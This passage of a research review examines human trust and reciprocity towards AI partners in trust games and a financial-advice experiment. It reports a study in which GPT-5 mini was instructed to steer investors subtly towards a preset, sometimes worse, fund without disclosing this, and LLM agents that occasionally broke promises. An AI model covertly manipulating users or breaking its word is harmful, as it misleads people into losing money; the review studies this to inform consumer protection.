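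A higher temperature should also make people less likely to continue after a gain. With a learning rate of 0.3, one gain raises the player's estimate from 0.5 to 0.65, and she then invests 82 per cent of the time at the lower temperature but 68 per cent at the higher one. Tan and colleagues saw no such difference after gains. Slower learning from losses may have offset the effect by leaving people with generally higher estimates of their AI partners.

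It might seem that someone who learns slowly from losses will get to the truth eventually and only needs more rounds. That is true if she learns equally slowly from gains. If the two rates differ, her estimate settles at the wrong value. The balance point is where the average rise from gains equals the average fall from losses. For a partner who returns money with probability *p*, that is

*V* = *p* × *a*(gain) / [*p* × *a*(gain) + (1 − *p*) × *a*(loss)]

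The next table gives the long-run average estimate for each of the three return rates, assuming the player sees a result in every round.

| True return rate | Gains 0.3, losses 0.3 | Gains 0.3, losses 0.1 | Gains 0.1, losses 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 50% |

A player with the rates in the middle column who starts at 50 per cent will, on average, never lower her estimate of the worst partner, because each rare gain raises it about as much as three losses lower it. The right-hand column shows the opposite error, in which a player rates a good partner no higher than 50 per cent.

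So a lower learning rate for losses to an AI could mean either that people are too forgiving of AI or that they are too hard on humans, depending on how fast they learn from gains. The investment curves support the first reading, because people responded to differences in the return rate with human partners but did not clearly do so with AI ones. Tan and colleagues make this finding sound too positive by calling trust in AI more "resilient", because people who go on trusting a partner that keeps the money three times out of four are failing to learn.

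### Why people might forgive an AI

People may take a loss to another person more personally, and this betrayal aversion would explain why they changed their behaviour more after a human kept the money than after a program caused the same loss. Participants may also have put the AI's behaviour down to a quirk of the program and expected it to pass. Neither explanation is established, since the model describes how much people changed their behaviour after a loss, not what they thought of it.

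Inattention is a less convincing explanation. Participants did choose more randomly with AI partners, as they would if they took little notice of what those partners did, but then they should also have learned less from gains, and there was no sign of that. Higher expectations of AI don't explain the result either. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing mistakes, perhaps because they had expected the algorithm to be close to perfect. In this experiment, people started with similar expectations of human and AI partners, and keeping the money doesn't show that a partner is incompetent.

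An earlier experiment suggests that people give more weight to results that fit their existing impression of a partner. In *Effects of Direct Social Experience on Trust Decisions and Neural Reward Circuitry*, Fareri, Chang and Delgado (2012) first had people play a computerised ball-tossing game with three fictional partners. One always threw them the ball, one never did, and one shared it equally between them and another player. Participants then played a trust game with the same partners, all of whom returned money about half the time. They learned more from gains with the partner who had been generous with the ball, and more from losses with the one who had left them out. If people assume that an AI means no harm, they might discount its defections in a similar way. But the analysis included only 18 participants, and the differences between partners barely reached statistical significance.

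The same experiment shows why fitted learning rates should be interpreted cautiously. Averaged over all the partners, the rate was 0.60 for gains and 0.06 for losses. At those rates, a single gain would raise an estimate of 0.5 to 0.80, while a single loss would lower it only to 0.47. The rates were almost the same when participants played a plain lottery, so people can be slow to learn from losses even when no AI is involved. When Fareri and colleagues refitted the same choices with a model that also estimated people's starting beliefs, the rate for gains dropped to 0.11, the rate for losses to 0.02, and the fitted temperature from 0.45 to 0.13. A model can explain the same behaviour with different combinations of beliefs, learning and randomness, so its learning rates don't directly measure how people think.

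People also don't always learn differently from gains and losses. *Ethnic discrimination unlearned* predicted that separate learning rates for the two would describe its trust game best, but found that a single rate did better. Its participants began with a bias based on their partners' ethnicity and lost it as they saw how the partners behaved. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, people instead acquired a bias through experience, although the partners gave them no reason to.

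The behavioural result is therefore firmer than the model's explanation of it. The researchers could count how often people stopped investing after a loss, which was less often when the partner was an AI. Any estimate of how much of this comes from slow learning and how much from random choice depends on the model.

### What the evidence justified

A simple Bayesian learner gives a standard for how quickly people should have learned. Before the first round, she treats every return rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After *k* returns in *n* rounds, her estimate of the chance of another return is

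(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Five returns in 20 rounds give 6/22, or about 27 per cent. Ten returns give 50 per cent, and fifteen give about 73 per cent. So twenty rounds are usually enough to tell the three kinds of partner apart.

Her updates follow the same formula as before, but her learning rate shrinks as evidence builds up, from 1/3 in the first round to 1/10 in the eighth and 1/22 in the twentieth. A weak reaction to a late loss can therefore be sensible, as it was for the experienced pharmacists. But unlike the forgiving player, she always gives gains and losses the same weight, so her estimate moves towards the true rate.

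Whether forgiving a partner costs money depends on the stakes as well as the odds of being repaid. In Fareri and colleagues' game, participants could keep $1 or share it with a partner, who received $3 and either returned $1.50 or kept everything. Sharing earns more on average than keeping the dollar only if the partner returns the money more than two-thirds of the time. The table compares the average earnings from keeping the dollar in all 20 rounds with those from sharing it every time, at these stakes and at two more generous ones.

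| Return rate | Keep every time | Invest, $1.50 if returned | Invest, $2 if returned | Invest, $3 if returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $20 | $7.50 | $10 | $15 |
| 50% | $20 | $15 | $20 | $30 |
| 75% | $20 | $22.50 | $30 | $45 |

Suppose the AI label leads someone to invest in two more rounds with each of the three partners. If a return pays $1.50, she loses on average $1.25 on the worst partner and 50 cents on the middle one, and gains 25 cents on the best, for a total loss of $1.50. If it pays $2, her gains and losses cancel out. If it pays $3, she is $3 better off, because two of the three partners are then worth trusting. But extra investment in the 25 per cent partner loses money at all three payoffs. These sums illustrate the cost of tolerance and are not an estimate of what Tan and colleagues' participants lost.

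Tolerating losses helps most when a good partner has a run of bad luck. Someone playing 20 rounds with a partner who returns money 75 per cent of the time has about a 64 per cent chance of seeing two losses in a row. If a player has correctly learned the 75 per cent rate and has a learning rate of 0.3, a single loss lowers her estimate to about 53 per cent. She needs two-thirds to break even, so she should stop if she believes that estimate. A Bayesian learner who has seen 15 returns in 20 rounds would still put the chance at 70 per cent after another loss, and would reach the break-even point only after a second.

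Stopping too early is expensive if the player also stops learning about the partner. In Fareri and colleagues' game, a player who kept her dollar saw no result for that round, so she learned nothing from it. A partner who returns money 75 per cent of the time still has a one in four chance of keeping it in the first round. If a return pays $2, a player who then keeps her dollar in all 19 remaining rounds forgoes an average of $9.50. Duncan and colleagues note that some experimenters avoid this problem by showing players what the partner would have done.

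Random choices can therefore be useful early on, because they sometimes bring a player back to a partner she has misjudged. Tan and colleagues describe the higher temperature with AI partners as exploration. But exploration helps only if enough rounds remain to use what one learns. In the last of the 20 rounds, investing at random in a bad partner only loses money. A single temperature for the whole game cannot distinguish exploration from careless choices. Slower learning from losses also makes exploration less useful, because people who return to a bad partner adjust less when it keeps the money again.

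### Fifty rounds, and partners that change

The preprint *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless* describes a longer trust game, with 50 rounds. The partners were either highly trustworthy or not, and the researchers presented them as humans or as AI agents. Over time, participants did invest more in the trustworthy partners and less in the untrustworthy ones.

This finding fits the broader evidence from repeated trust games better than the flat response to AI partners in Tan and colleagues' experiment does. Both findings can be right, because people may learn which partners are good and still give too little weight to each loss to an AI. The extra rounds may also have helped people learn. If a player's learning rate is only 0.03 for both gains and losses, her estimate of a partner who returns money a quarter of the time will fall from 50 per cent to about 39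 in 20 rounds, and to about 30 in 50. More rounds would not correct her estimate if she learned faster from gains than from losses.

Participants in the 50-round game also adapted when they faced a different partner in every round. They had no history with any of these partners, so they must have been learning about partners in general. This is sensible if the partners are similar. A customer who has caught one shop's chatbot pushing expensive extras has some reason to be careful with the next shop's chatbot, which may have the same incentive, though her caution would be a mistake if it did not.

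In both experiments, the partners followed a script. A partner with a 25 per cent return rate was equally untrustworthy in every round and could not gain anything by first winning the player's confidence. Real partners respond to each other. According to Duncan and colleagues, people who play live against another person often use tit-for-tat, so a trustee who keeps the money risks getting nothing in the next round. Unlike a partner with fixed bad odds, an opportunist who behaves well until the stakes rise misleads the player in the early rounds.

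Some researchers have studied partners whose trustworthiness changes during the game. In *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others*, a model with separate learning rates for gains and losses again described people's choices best. Such changes also alter what counts as good learning. Suppose a partner returns the money in 15 of the first 20 rounds and then always keeps it. Each further investment loses the player $1, and she stops when her estimate of the chance of a return falls below 50 per cent, the break-even point if a return pays $2.

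| How the player learns | Estimate before the change | Losses in a row before she stops |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of 0.3 for gains and losses | 75% | 2 |
| Rate of 0.3 for gains, 0.1 for losses | 90% | 6 |
| Bayesian, assuming fixed odds | 73% | 11 |

The first two players' starting estimates are the long-run averages from the earlier table. The Bayesian learner was the best judge of a partner with fixed odds, but she is the slowest to react here because she wrongly assumes that the partner cannot change, so she gives the 20 old rounds as much weight as the new ones. The player who overreacted to bad luck now loses only $2.

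## Whether people repay an AI that cooperates

Suppose a shop's chatbot gives up a commission by comparing two vacuum cleaners honestly. A customer takes its advice, then buys the recommended machine from another shop for £5 less. If a human assistant had spent half an hour with him, he might have felt that he owed her the sale. That feeling is part of reciprocity, the tendency to return good treatment with good and bad with bad, even when doing so leaves us worse off. Reciprocity gives human advisers a reason to be honest, because customers who feel indebted reward honesty. Several experiments have tested whether people feel and act this way towards an AI.

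### Cooperation expected but not returned

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with 1,975 Americans from Mechanical Turk. Each person played a single game once and knew whether the other player was a human or an AI. In the trust game, the trustor could end the game immediately, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the trustee. The trustee then chose between 70 points for each player and 100 points for herself with nothing for the trustor. Each point was worth 2 cents.

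The researchers first recorded how often humans cooperated with each other, then programmed the AI to cooperate at the same rate. Participants read that the AI's developers wanted it to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions in much the way people are.

A trustor who cares only about money should trust if the chance that the trustee will share is above 30/70, or about 43 per cent. Of the human trustees, 75 per cent shared with a human, and the AI shared at the same rate, so trusting either one earned 52.5 points on average, compared with 30 for not trusting. Most people trusted, 74 per cent when paired with a human and 78 per cent when paired with the AI. They showed no sign of the caution that Dvorak and colleagues found towards ChatGPT.

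Trustees behaved very differently. They expected an AI to trust them about as often as a human would, but once it had, only 34 per cent shared the money. The rest took an extra 60 cents and left the AI with nothing. Fear of being cheated cannot explain this, because the trustee moved last and already knew the AI had cooperated.

| Game and role | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
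|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, trustor | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, trustee | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

In the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, a similar game in which both players get nothing if neither cooperates, the two players chose at the same time. People again cooperated less with the AI than with a human, even when they expected it to cooperate. Among people who expected their partner to cooperate, 71 per cent cooperated with a human and 54 per cent with the AI in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 73 and 57 per cent in chicken. The evidence for an overall difference is weaker in these two games than in the trust game, because Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests and both p-values would be just above .05 with the usual two-sided tests.

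The stag hunt tested whether people simply like to beat machines. Players got 100 points each if both cooperated, but if only one did, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got nothing. To score more than a cooperating AI, a player therefore had to give up 50 points, and few did. People cooperated with the AI nearly as often as with a human, though they were more likely to give selfish reasons when explaining in writing why they cooperated with the AI.

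Because the AI stood to gain 40 points if the trustee shared, she might argue that it had done her no favour. Karpus and colleagues designed their ninth experiment to remove that excuse. The participant first chose whether to continue the game. If she did, her partner could either end it safely or hand the final decision back to her. Handing it back could not benefit the partner and might leave it with nothing. The participant then chose between $1 for each of them and $2 for herself. Of the 49 people who received this favour from a human, 43 per cent shared, compared with only 22 per cent of the 51 who received it from the AI. Yet all 51 had chosen to continue, which made sense only if they expected the AI to be kind.

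### Guilt in the United States and Japan

People who kept all the money in that last game said they felt much less guilty if they had taken it from an AI. Guilt may be why many people share with a stranger who cannot punish them and whom they will never meet again.

A comparison with Japan fits this explanation. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people there and compared them with the earlier American participants. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, and Japanese participants at 2.5. Japanese trustees shared with the AI 56 per cent of the time and with a human 66 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with both at almost the same rate, 42 and 41 per cent.

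The guilt ratings come only from people who exploited their partner, so they may leave out those who would have felt worst. The difference between the rates of sharing with the AI (56 per cent) and with humans (66 per cent) was not statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise. If the rate for humans was 66 per cent, the published confidence interval allows a rate for the AI of about 39 to 71 per cent. The data support the claim that exploitation was weaker in Japan than in the United States, but do not establish that it was absent in Japan.

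### When a person gets the machine's money

Many readers will side with the Americans, because a program has no use for money and someone who takes 100 points instead of sharing 140 with it harms nobody. Even a generous person could do this with a clear conscience, and Karpus and colleagues accept that exploiting a machine without feelings may often be rational. If this fully explains why people exploit an AI, they should treat it like a human when a real person receives its earnings.

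*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) tested that prediction with 899 American decision-makers. Each made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of them better for the decision-maker. Some just divided the money, while others responded to a partner who could hand them the decision. The researchers varied who would get the partner's share.

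| Partner | Who got the partner's share | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 30% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24% |
| Machine | Its programmer | 24% |
| Machine | Participants were not told | 14% |
| Machine | The machine | 13% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9% |

People were less generous to machines than to humans, but the gap shrank by about two-thirds when a real person received the machine's money. Most of the apparent meanness towards machines was therefore reasonable, since it left nobody worse off. But people were still less generous when their money reached a person through a machine. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that this is because the machine makes the recipient seem more distant.

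People who were not told where the money went behaved as if the machine kept it. After comparing what participants believed with the answers in a follow-up study, von Schenk and colleagues concluded that people form such beliefs in a self-serving way. These beliefs may also have affected earlier research, since 132 of the 160 studies they reviewed had left out where the money went. Similarly, a customer who doesn't think about who runs a chatbot can easily assume that nobody loses when she takes advantage of it.

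In a follow-up to their trust game, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. People still exploited it, but taking money from an institution is different from taking it from a particular person. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the second case, using an artificial agent that behaved like a human and played on behalf of one, at Universitat Jaume I in Spain. In a single prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated with the agent as readily as with a human, which conflicts with the American result. When they played repeatedly, they cooperated less with the agent than with a human and were more likely to defect against it while expecting it to cooperate.

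In a repeated game, exploiting a partner can be a mistake even for someone who feels no obligation to reciprocate. With Karpus and colleagues' payoffs, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 100 points instead of 70. If she then cooperates while the partner copies her defection, she gets nothing in the next round. She earns 100 points over the two rounds, compared with 140 for steady cooperation. Defecting earns more only in the last round or against a partner that never retaliates. People who exploit an artificial agent early in a long game may therefore be wrong about how it will respond, as well as indifferent to the person it represents.

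### Loans approved by an algorithm

The argument that people owe a machine nothing is weakest when a person supplies the money and the machine only makes the decision. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) examines this case with a modified trust game about credit, in which lenders either decided on a loan themselves or delegated the decision to a human agent or an algorithm. Borrowers were less likely to repay after the lender had delegated, and the drop was larger with an algorithm than with a human agent, even though the financial incentives and what the players could observe were the same in each case.

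Borrowers explained that the lender had made little effort and had hardly been involved. This is partly reasonable, because a lender who chooses to approve a request shows confidence in that borrower, while an algorithm may approve anyone whose figures meet its threshold. If people repay in return for kindness, an automatic approval gives them less reason to repay. But a default cost the lender just as much whether she or an algorithm approved the loan. The explanation may also be partly an excuse, since borrowers who kept the money had good reason to look for one.

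Lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human agent, but borrowers repaid less after an algorithm had decided. A small drop in repayment can be expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that a lender makes loans of $100, is due $110 back on each, and gets nothing from borrowers who default. If 95 per cent repay, she earns $4.50 per loan on average. If automation lowers repayment to 90 per cent, she loses $1 per loan. The algorithm would then have to save her $5.50 per loan, or pick better borrowers, to make up the difference. A lender should therefore count lost goodwill as a cost of automation.

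### Whether users can keep an adviser honest

An operator that gives up a commission to offer honest advice is in the same position as the trustor in Karpus and colleagues' game. It accepts a smaller gain now and hopes the customer will make this worthwhile later. At the American rate of sharing, an AI trustor earned an average of 24 points by trusting a person, less than the 30 it could have kept by ending the game. At the Japanese rate, it would earn 39. A system that learned from its own earnings would therefore stop cooperating with American players but continue cooperating with Japanese ones. Karpus and colleagues warn that AI systems may become less cooperative if they learn from how people treat them.

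Customers can reward good advice without feeling indebted, though. Someone who returns to her bank's chatbot because it saved her money is as valuable to the bank as someone who returns out of gratitude. The reputation models require only that customers look after their own interests and can tell good advice from bad.

A sense of debt or grievance matters when a customer would lose more than she gains by rewarding or punishing the adviser. Suppose a bank overcharges 100 customers by $20 each, and each customer's future business is worth $200 to it. Switching banks takes an afternoon, which a customer values at $50, so one who thinks only of her own money will put up with the overcharge. An angry one may leave anyway. The bank makes $2,000 from overcharging and loses $200 for each customer who leaves, so it loses money overall if more than ten leave, but still gains $1,000 if only five do.

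Karpus and colleagues studied how people repay good treatment, so their results don't show how many customers would leave in anger. Other evidence suggests that people may not punish an AI much either. Tan and colleagues' participants were less likely to stop investing after a loss if an AI had kept their money. If users neither reward an honest AI adviser at their own expense nor punish a dishonest one, its operator has less reason to be honest than a human adviser does.

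A reputation for kindness doesn't protect an AI from exploitation either. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and exchanged messages with a new partner before each round. Some AI partners always cooperated. Participants rated these partners as more trustworthy, likable and fair than human partners, but cooperated with them less than people did with each other.

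When the researchers told the AI to be fair, people cooperated with it about as often as they did with humans. Being fair meant balancing its own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for itself. These agents sometimes broke their promises. Wang and colleagues found that occasional broken promises went along with more human cooperation, and frequent ones with much less. This doesn't show that an adviser should cheat now and then, because the fair agents also wrote different messages and made people expect other participants to cooperate, and either could have produced the result. Since each round brought a new partner, participants had little reason to fear retaliation from an agent they had cheated.

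People have a selfish reason to treat a partner well when it can respond in later rounds. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people chatted with GPT-5.2 and played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. Cooperation was high, and at first about as common as between humans. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports that such incentives help people overcome a bias against partners they assume to be machines.

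When an AI gives advice, its operator is better able than its customers to respond to how the other side behaves. The operator can raise prices or accept more commission if customers are disloyal, and can see from its sales figures whether honesty is profitable. A customer who feels no debt or anger towards a chatbot will leave only if she notices bad advice and leaving is in her interest.

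## A bank's chatbot that recommends the worse fund

Bad investment advice is hard to notice, because a poor fund may do well for years by luck. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) avoided this problem by offering people two funds, one of which was certain to leave them with less money than the other. A chatbot promoted the better fund to some participants and the worse fund to others. The researchers also told some participants that a bank had a financial interest in their choice.

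### Why one fund is always worse

Both funds track the same fictional share index, so they differ only in their fees. Fund A deducts 2 units from every contribution and takes 9 per cent of the final value. Fund B deducts 6 units from every contribution and takes 3 per cent of the final value. The amount an investor pays in determines which fund is cheaper overall.

Suppose she contributes *x* in each period. The fund deducts a fixed fee *β* from each contribution and takes a share *α* of the final value. If *G* is what one unit invested in every period would grow to, she ends up with

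(*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*)*G*

*G* is the same for both funds, so it cannot affect which one pays more. She only has to compare the two funds' values of (*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*), which she can work out before she knows how the market will perform.

| Contribution | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 | A |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

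The two funds pay the same when the contribution is

[*β*(B) × (1 − *α*(B)) − *β*(A) × (1 − *α*(A))] / [*α*(A) − *α*(B)] = (6 × 0.97 − 2 × 0.91) / (0.09 − 0.03) ≈ 66.7

Below that amount A always pays more, and above it B always does. An investor's attitude to risk makes no difference.

She can also take a shortcut by expressing the fixed fee as a percentage of her contribution and adding the other fee. At a contribution of 45, A costs 4.4 + 9 = 13.4 per cent and B costs 13.3 + 3 = 16.3 per cent. Greubel and colleagues set the fees so that this shortcut always gives the right fund.

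### The advisers

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, in April and May 2026. Of the 3,700 people in the final sample, 2,300 played investors and the rest played banks or advisers. Each investor received 100 units, worth 25 pence, in each of six periods. She decided once how much of every 100 to put into the index, with a minimum of 15, and the rest earned no interest. She saw the exact fees only after that decision, so advice could affect which fund she chose but not how much she invested. At the end she received the value of her savings plus a fixed £2.50.

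Three hundred investors chose without advice. Another 600 consulted a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers presented simply as an AI adviser. A random draw decided which fund it would promote. Its instructions were to steer undecided investors "subtly" towards that fund, never to deviate from it and never to mention the commitment, but they included no suggested arguments. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99 per cent of the time, so its bad advice did not come from a lack of ability.

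Another 600 investors used the same chatbot, presented as their bank's. They read that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. The bonus was £2.50 if they chose the promoted fund, but they weren't told the amount or which fund would trigger it. A further 600 investors each chatted with a lay adviser, another participant who stood to earn the same £2.50. The last 200 chatted with people who said they worked as financial advisers, on the same terms.

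### Good advice and bad advice

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64% |
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% | 61% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% | 63% |
| Lay adviser | 80% | 49% | 64% |
| Financial professional | 82% | 38% | 60% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of investors choosing the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Without advice, 36 of every 100 investors chose the worse fund. Good advice corrected the equivalent of about two-thirds of those mistakes, while bad advice misled the equivalent of nearly half of the 64 who would have chosen well. These effects almost cancelled out, so investors as a whole did about as well as they would have without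 advice. A real bank would not choose at random which fund to promote, and if it always promoted the one that earned it more, its customers could expect results closer to the middle column.

Greubel and colleagues predicted that disclosing the bank's interest would weaken the chatbot's influence, but they detected no change. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the results with and without the disclosure differed by 0.8 points. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −7 to +9 points, so the disclosure could have undone at most about a third of the damage.

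The bank's chatbot also moved choices further than lay advisers did, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 when promoting the worse one. Professional advisers came closer to the chatbots. Their good advice moved choices 6.4 points less than that of the two chatbots combined, though the statistical evidence for this gap was weak, and their bad advice did not differ significantly in effect. This fits with *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders argued for right and wrong answers in a quiz. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, AI advice did not significantly change what people gave, but the AI mostly approved of their existing plans.

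Every human adviser had a disclosed interest, so the study does not show how investors would have treated the same people without one, or that disclosure works better for human advisers than for chatbots. In Kormylo's experiment, however, a warning of self-interest put people off a human adviser but not an algorithm. In the chatbot study, the researchers also ran the groups one after another instead of assigning people to them at random. As a result, 38 per cent of the investors without advice came from Africa, compared with 16 per cent of those with a lay adviser. Adjusting for such differences changed the main estimates very little.

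The effect of advice depended heavily on how much people had invested.

| Share choosing the better fund | No advice | Bank's chatbot promoted it | Bank's chatbot promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested 66 or less (A is better) | 28% | 86% | 19% |
| Invested 67 or more (B is better) | 88% | 93% | 48% |

Those who invested more scored higher on a test of financial literacy and seem to have understood the fees much better. But 88 per cent of the larger investors and 72 per cent of the smaller ones chose B when they had no advice. Many may have looked for the lower percentage fee, which is the right rule for large contributions but the wrong one for small ones. That could explain why so many of the larger investors gave up a correct choice, since someone who picked the right fund by a rule of thumb has no calculation to set against a plausible argument for the other one.

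### Argument or motive

The transcripts suggest that investors responded to what the chatbot said about the funds. Chatbots used fees as an argument in 91 per cent of conversations, and human advisers did so in 81 per cent. Human advisers more often gave other reasons, such as better returns, although two funds that track the same index cannot differ in performance before fees. Investors did not talk longer with chatbots than with human advisers, and with both they most often sent only one message.

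Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each adviser was on a scale from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisers were human. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Each extra point on the scale was associated with a 6.6 percentage point higher chance that the investor chose the promoted fund. Adjusting for these scores reduced the gap in success between chatbots and humans from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, but the gap was 6.3 when the researchers also adjusted for features of the language such as tone. GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbots' advice, so it may have given its own style higher ratings, but ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 led to similar results. The analysis was exploratory and doesn't establish that better arguments caused the difference. The AI label may also have made people more receptive.

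Together with the lack of any effect from the bank's interest, these results suggest that people judged the argument and paid little attention to the motive. This can be reasonable, because a sound argument is still sound when a bank makes it. But in this case an adviser could make a true argument for either fund, since fund A takes less from each contribution and fund B takes less at the end. The motive matters here because an investor needs to combine the two fees, and an adviser that wants to sell one fund has a reason to mention only the fee that favours it.

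Other explanations are possible. Investors may not have noticed the disclosure, which was one sentence in a long set of instructions. The two comprehension questions covered the savings plan but not the bonus. Investors who did notice the disclosure may have wrongly assumed that the bank earned more when they chose well, since they read only that the size of the bonus depended on their choice.

They also had little reason to worry about being misled. If the index grew at its average rate, choosing the wrong fund cost someone who invested all 100 units about 5.6 pence, and someone who invested 45 about 3.6 pence. An investor who suspected a trick might have thought the loss too small to be worth a calculation. Some may even have been happy to lose that much so that another participant could earn a bonus. That willingness would have offset any extra distrust of the bank. But kindness cannot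 explain the neutral chatbot's influence, because nobody else gained from its advice.

Another possibility is that investors could not compare the fees themselves. The shortcut takes only a division and an addition for each fund, but more than a third of people chose wrongly without advice. Knowing the bank's motive doesn't help someone who has no better way to choose. Without advice, the smaller investors were right 28 per cent of the time on average, which is worse than tossing a coin. Following a chatbot that promoted a fund at random would have made them right half the time, and those with the bank's chatbot were right 52 per cent of the time. For the larger investors, the bank's chatbot lowered the average from 88 to 71 per cent.

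The experiment cannot separate these explanations. A follow-up could state which fund earned the bank its bonus, check that investors understood this, and give some of them the total cost of each fund. If people who had all this information still followed bad advice, it would be much clearer that they were ignoring the motive.

### Disclosure by human advisers

Earlier experiments with human advisers had found that disclosing a conflict of interest could fail to protect people or even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their interest. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for this, and earned less than they would have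 without the disclosure.

A human adviser who discloses a conflict of interest may exaggerate to make up for the scepticism he expects. He may also feel less obliged to protect clients once he has warned them. A chatbot with fixed instructions does neither, so disclosure should be safer in that respect. But its operator could tell it to push the worse fund harder once the law requires disclosure.

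An experiment with dice is the closest human parallel to the two funds. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes how people chose between two die rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. In pilot tests, about 92 per cent preferred the better roll. Some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the other person chose the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52 per cent of people complied if they did not know about the conflict of interest, and 81 per cent complied if the adviser had disclosed it.

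People who read the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing might have suggested that they thought the adviser was corrupt, and they did not want to seem unwilling to help. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments on this effect. People resisted bad advice more often if they could decide in private, had time to think, or learned about the conflict secretly from someone other than the adviser.

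There was much less social pressure to comply than in the dice experiment, because a chatbot has no feelings to hurt and Greubel and colleagues' investors learned about the bonus from the experimenters' instructions. This may be why the disclosure did not make bad advice more effective, but it doesn't explain why the disclosure failed to help. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people tend to start from the advice they get and adjust too little. They also point out that people may ignore a disclosure if they have no idea how the conflict of interest will change the advice. The investors with the bank's chatbot did not know which fund it had an incentive to recommend.

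Some laboratory studies have found that disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these studies made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. In one of them, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave figures outside it. Feedback then often made the lie obvious to the people they had advised. A doctor or banker can usually say he believed his own advice, and he may have. The chatbot's advice was similarly hard to condemn, because the fund it promoted always had one lower fee.

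Disclosure can also harm honest advisers. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,766 people, in which disclosure reduced trust in advisers even when their advice was good and people had enough information to see that. But investors followed the bank chatbot's good advice slightly more often than the neutral chatbot's. If the disclosure had reduced their trust in good and bad advice equally, the gains and losses would have cancelled out. Investors needed information that helped them tell good advice from bad, such as which fund paid the bank.

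A second opinion can provide that information. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to biased advice when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. But they did so only when they got both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could easily see that the biased advice was inaccurate.

### Rules for banks and checks for customers

Greubel and colleagues conclude that disclosure may not protect investors enough. The European Union's AI Act generally requires companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI, but that doesn't reveal whose interests the AI serves. MiFID II, the EU's rules on investment services, goes further where it applies. Firms must act in their clients' best interests and must not reward staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. The researchers want regulators to clarify that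 a similar limit applies to programming a chatbot to favour a product. They note that MiFID II may not cover a chatbot that only recommends a provider.

They also propose a test for products like the worse fund. If two available products offer the same benefits, and one sometimes pays less than the other but never more, a firm should not recommend the lower-paying one without recording a reason specific to the client. This test would have caught the bad advice in the experiment. It would catch less in practice, because real products seldom differ only in their fees, and a bank could add a minor feature to make the comparison harder. The better fund may also change when a customer changes her contribution, so someone who starts at 45 units and later moves to 100 would need a new comparison.

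Another proposal is to audit chatbots when customer satisfaction is unusually low. On a five-point scale, people who used the neutral chatbot rated its advice 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The difference is statistically clear, but a bank may not notice a problem if misled customers still rate the advice 3.75. The researchers accept that measuring satisfaction cannot replace comparing the products. In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), Herweg says providers should be required to align their AI advice with customers' interests and to have it monitored and audited.

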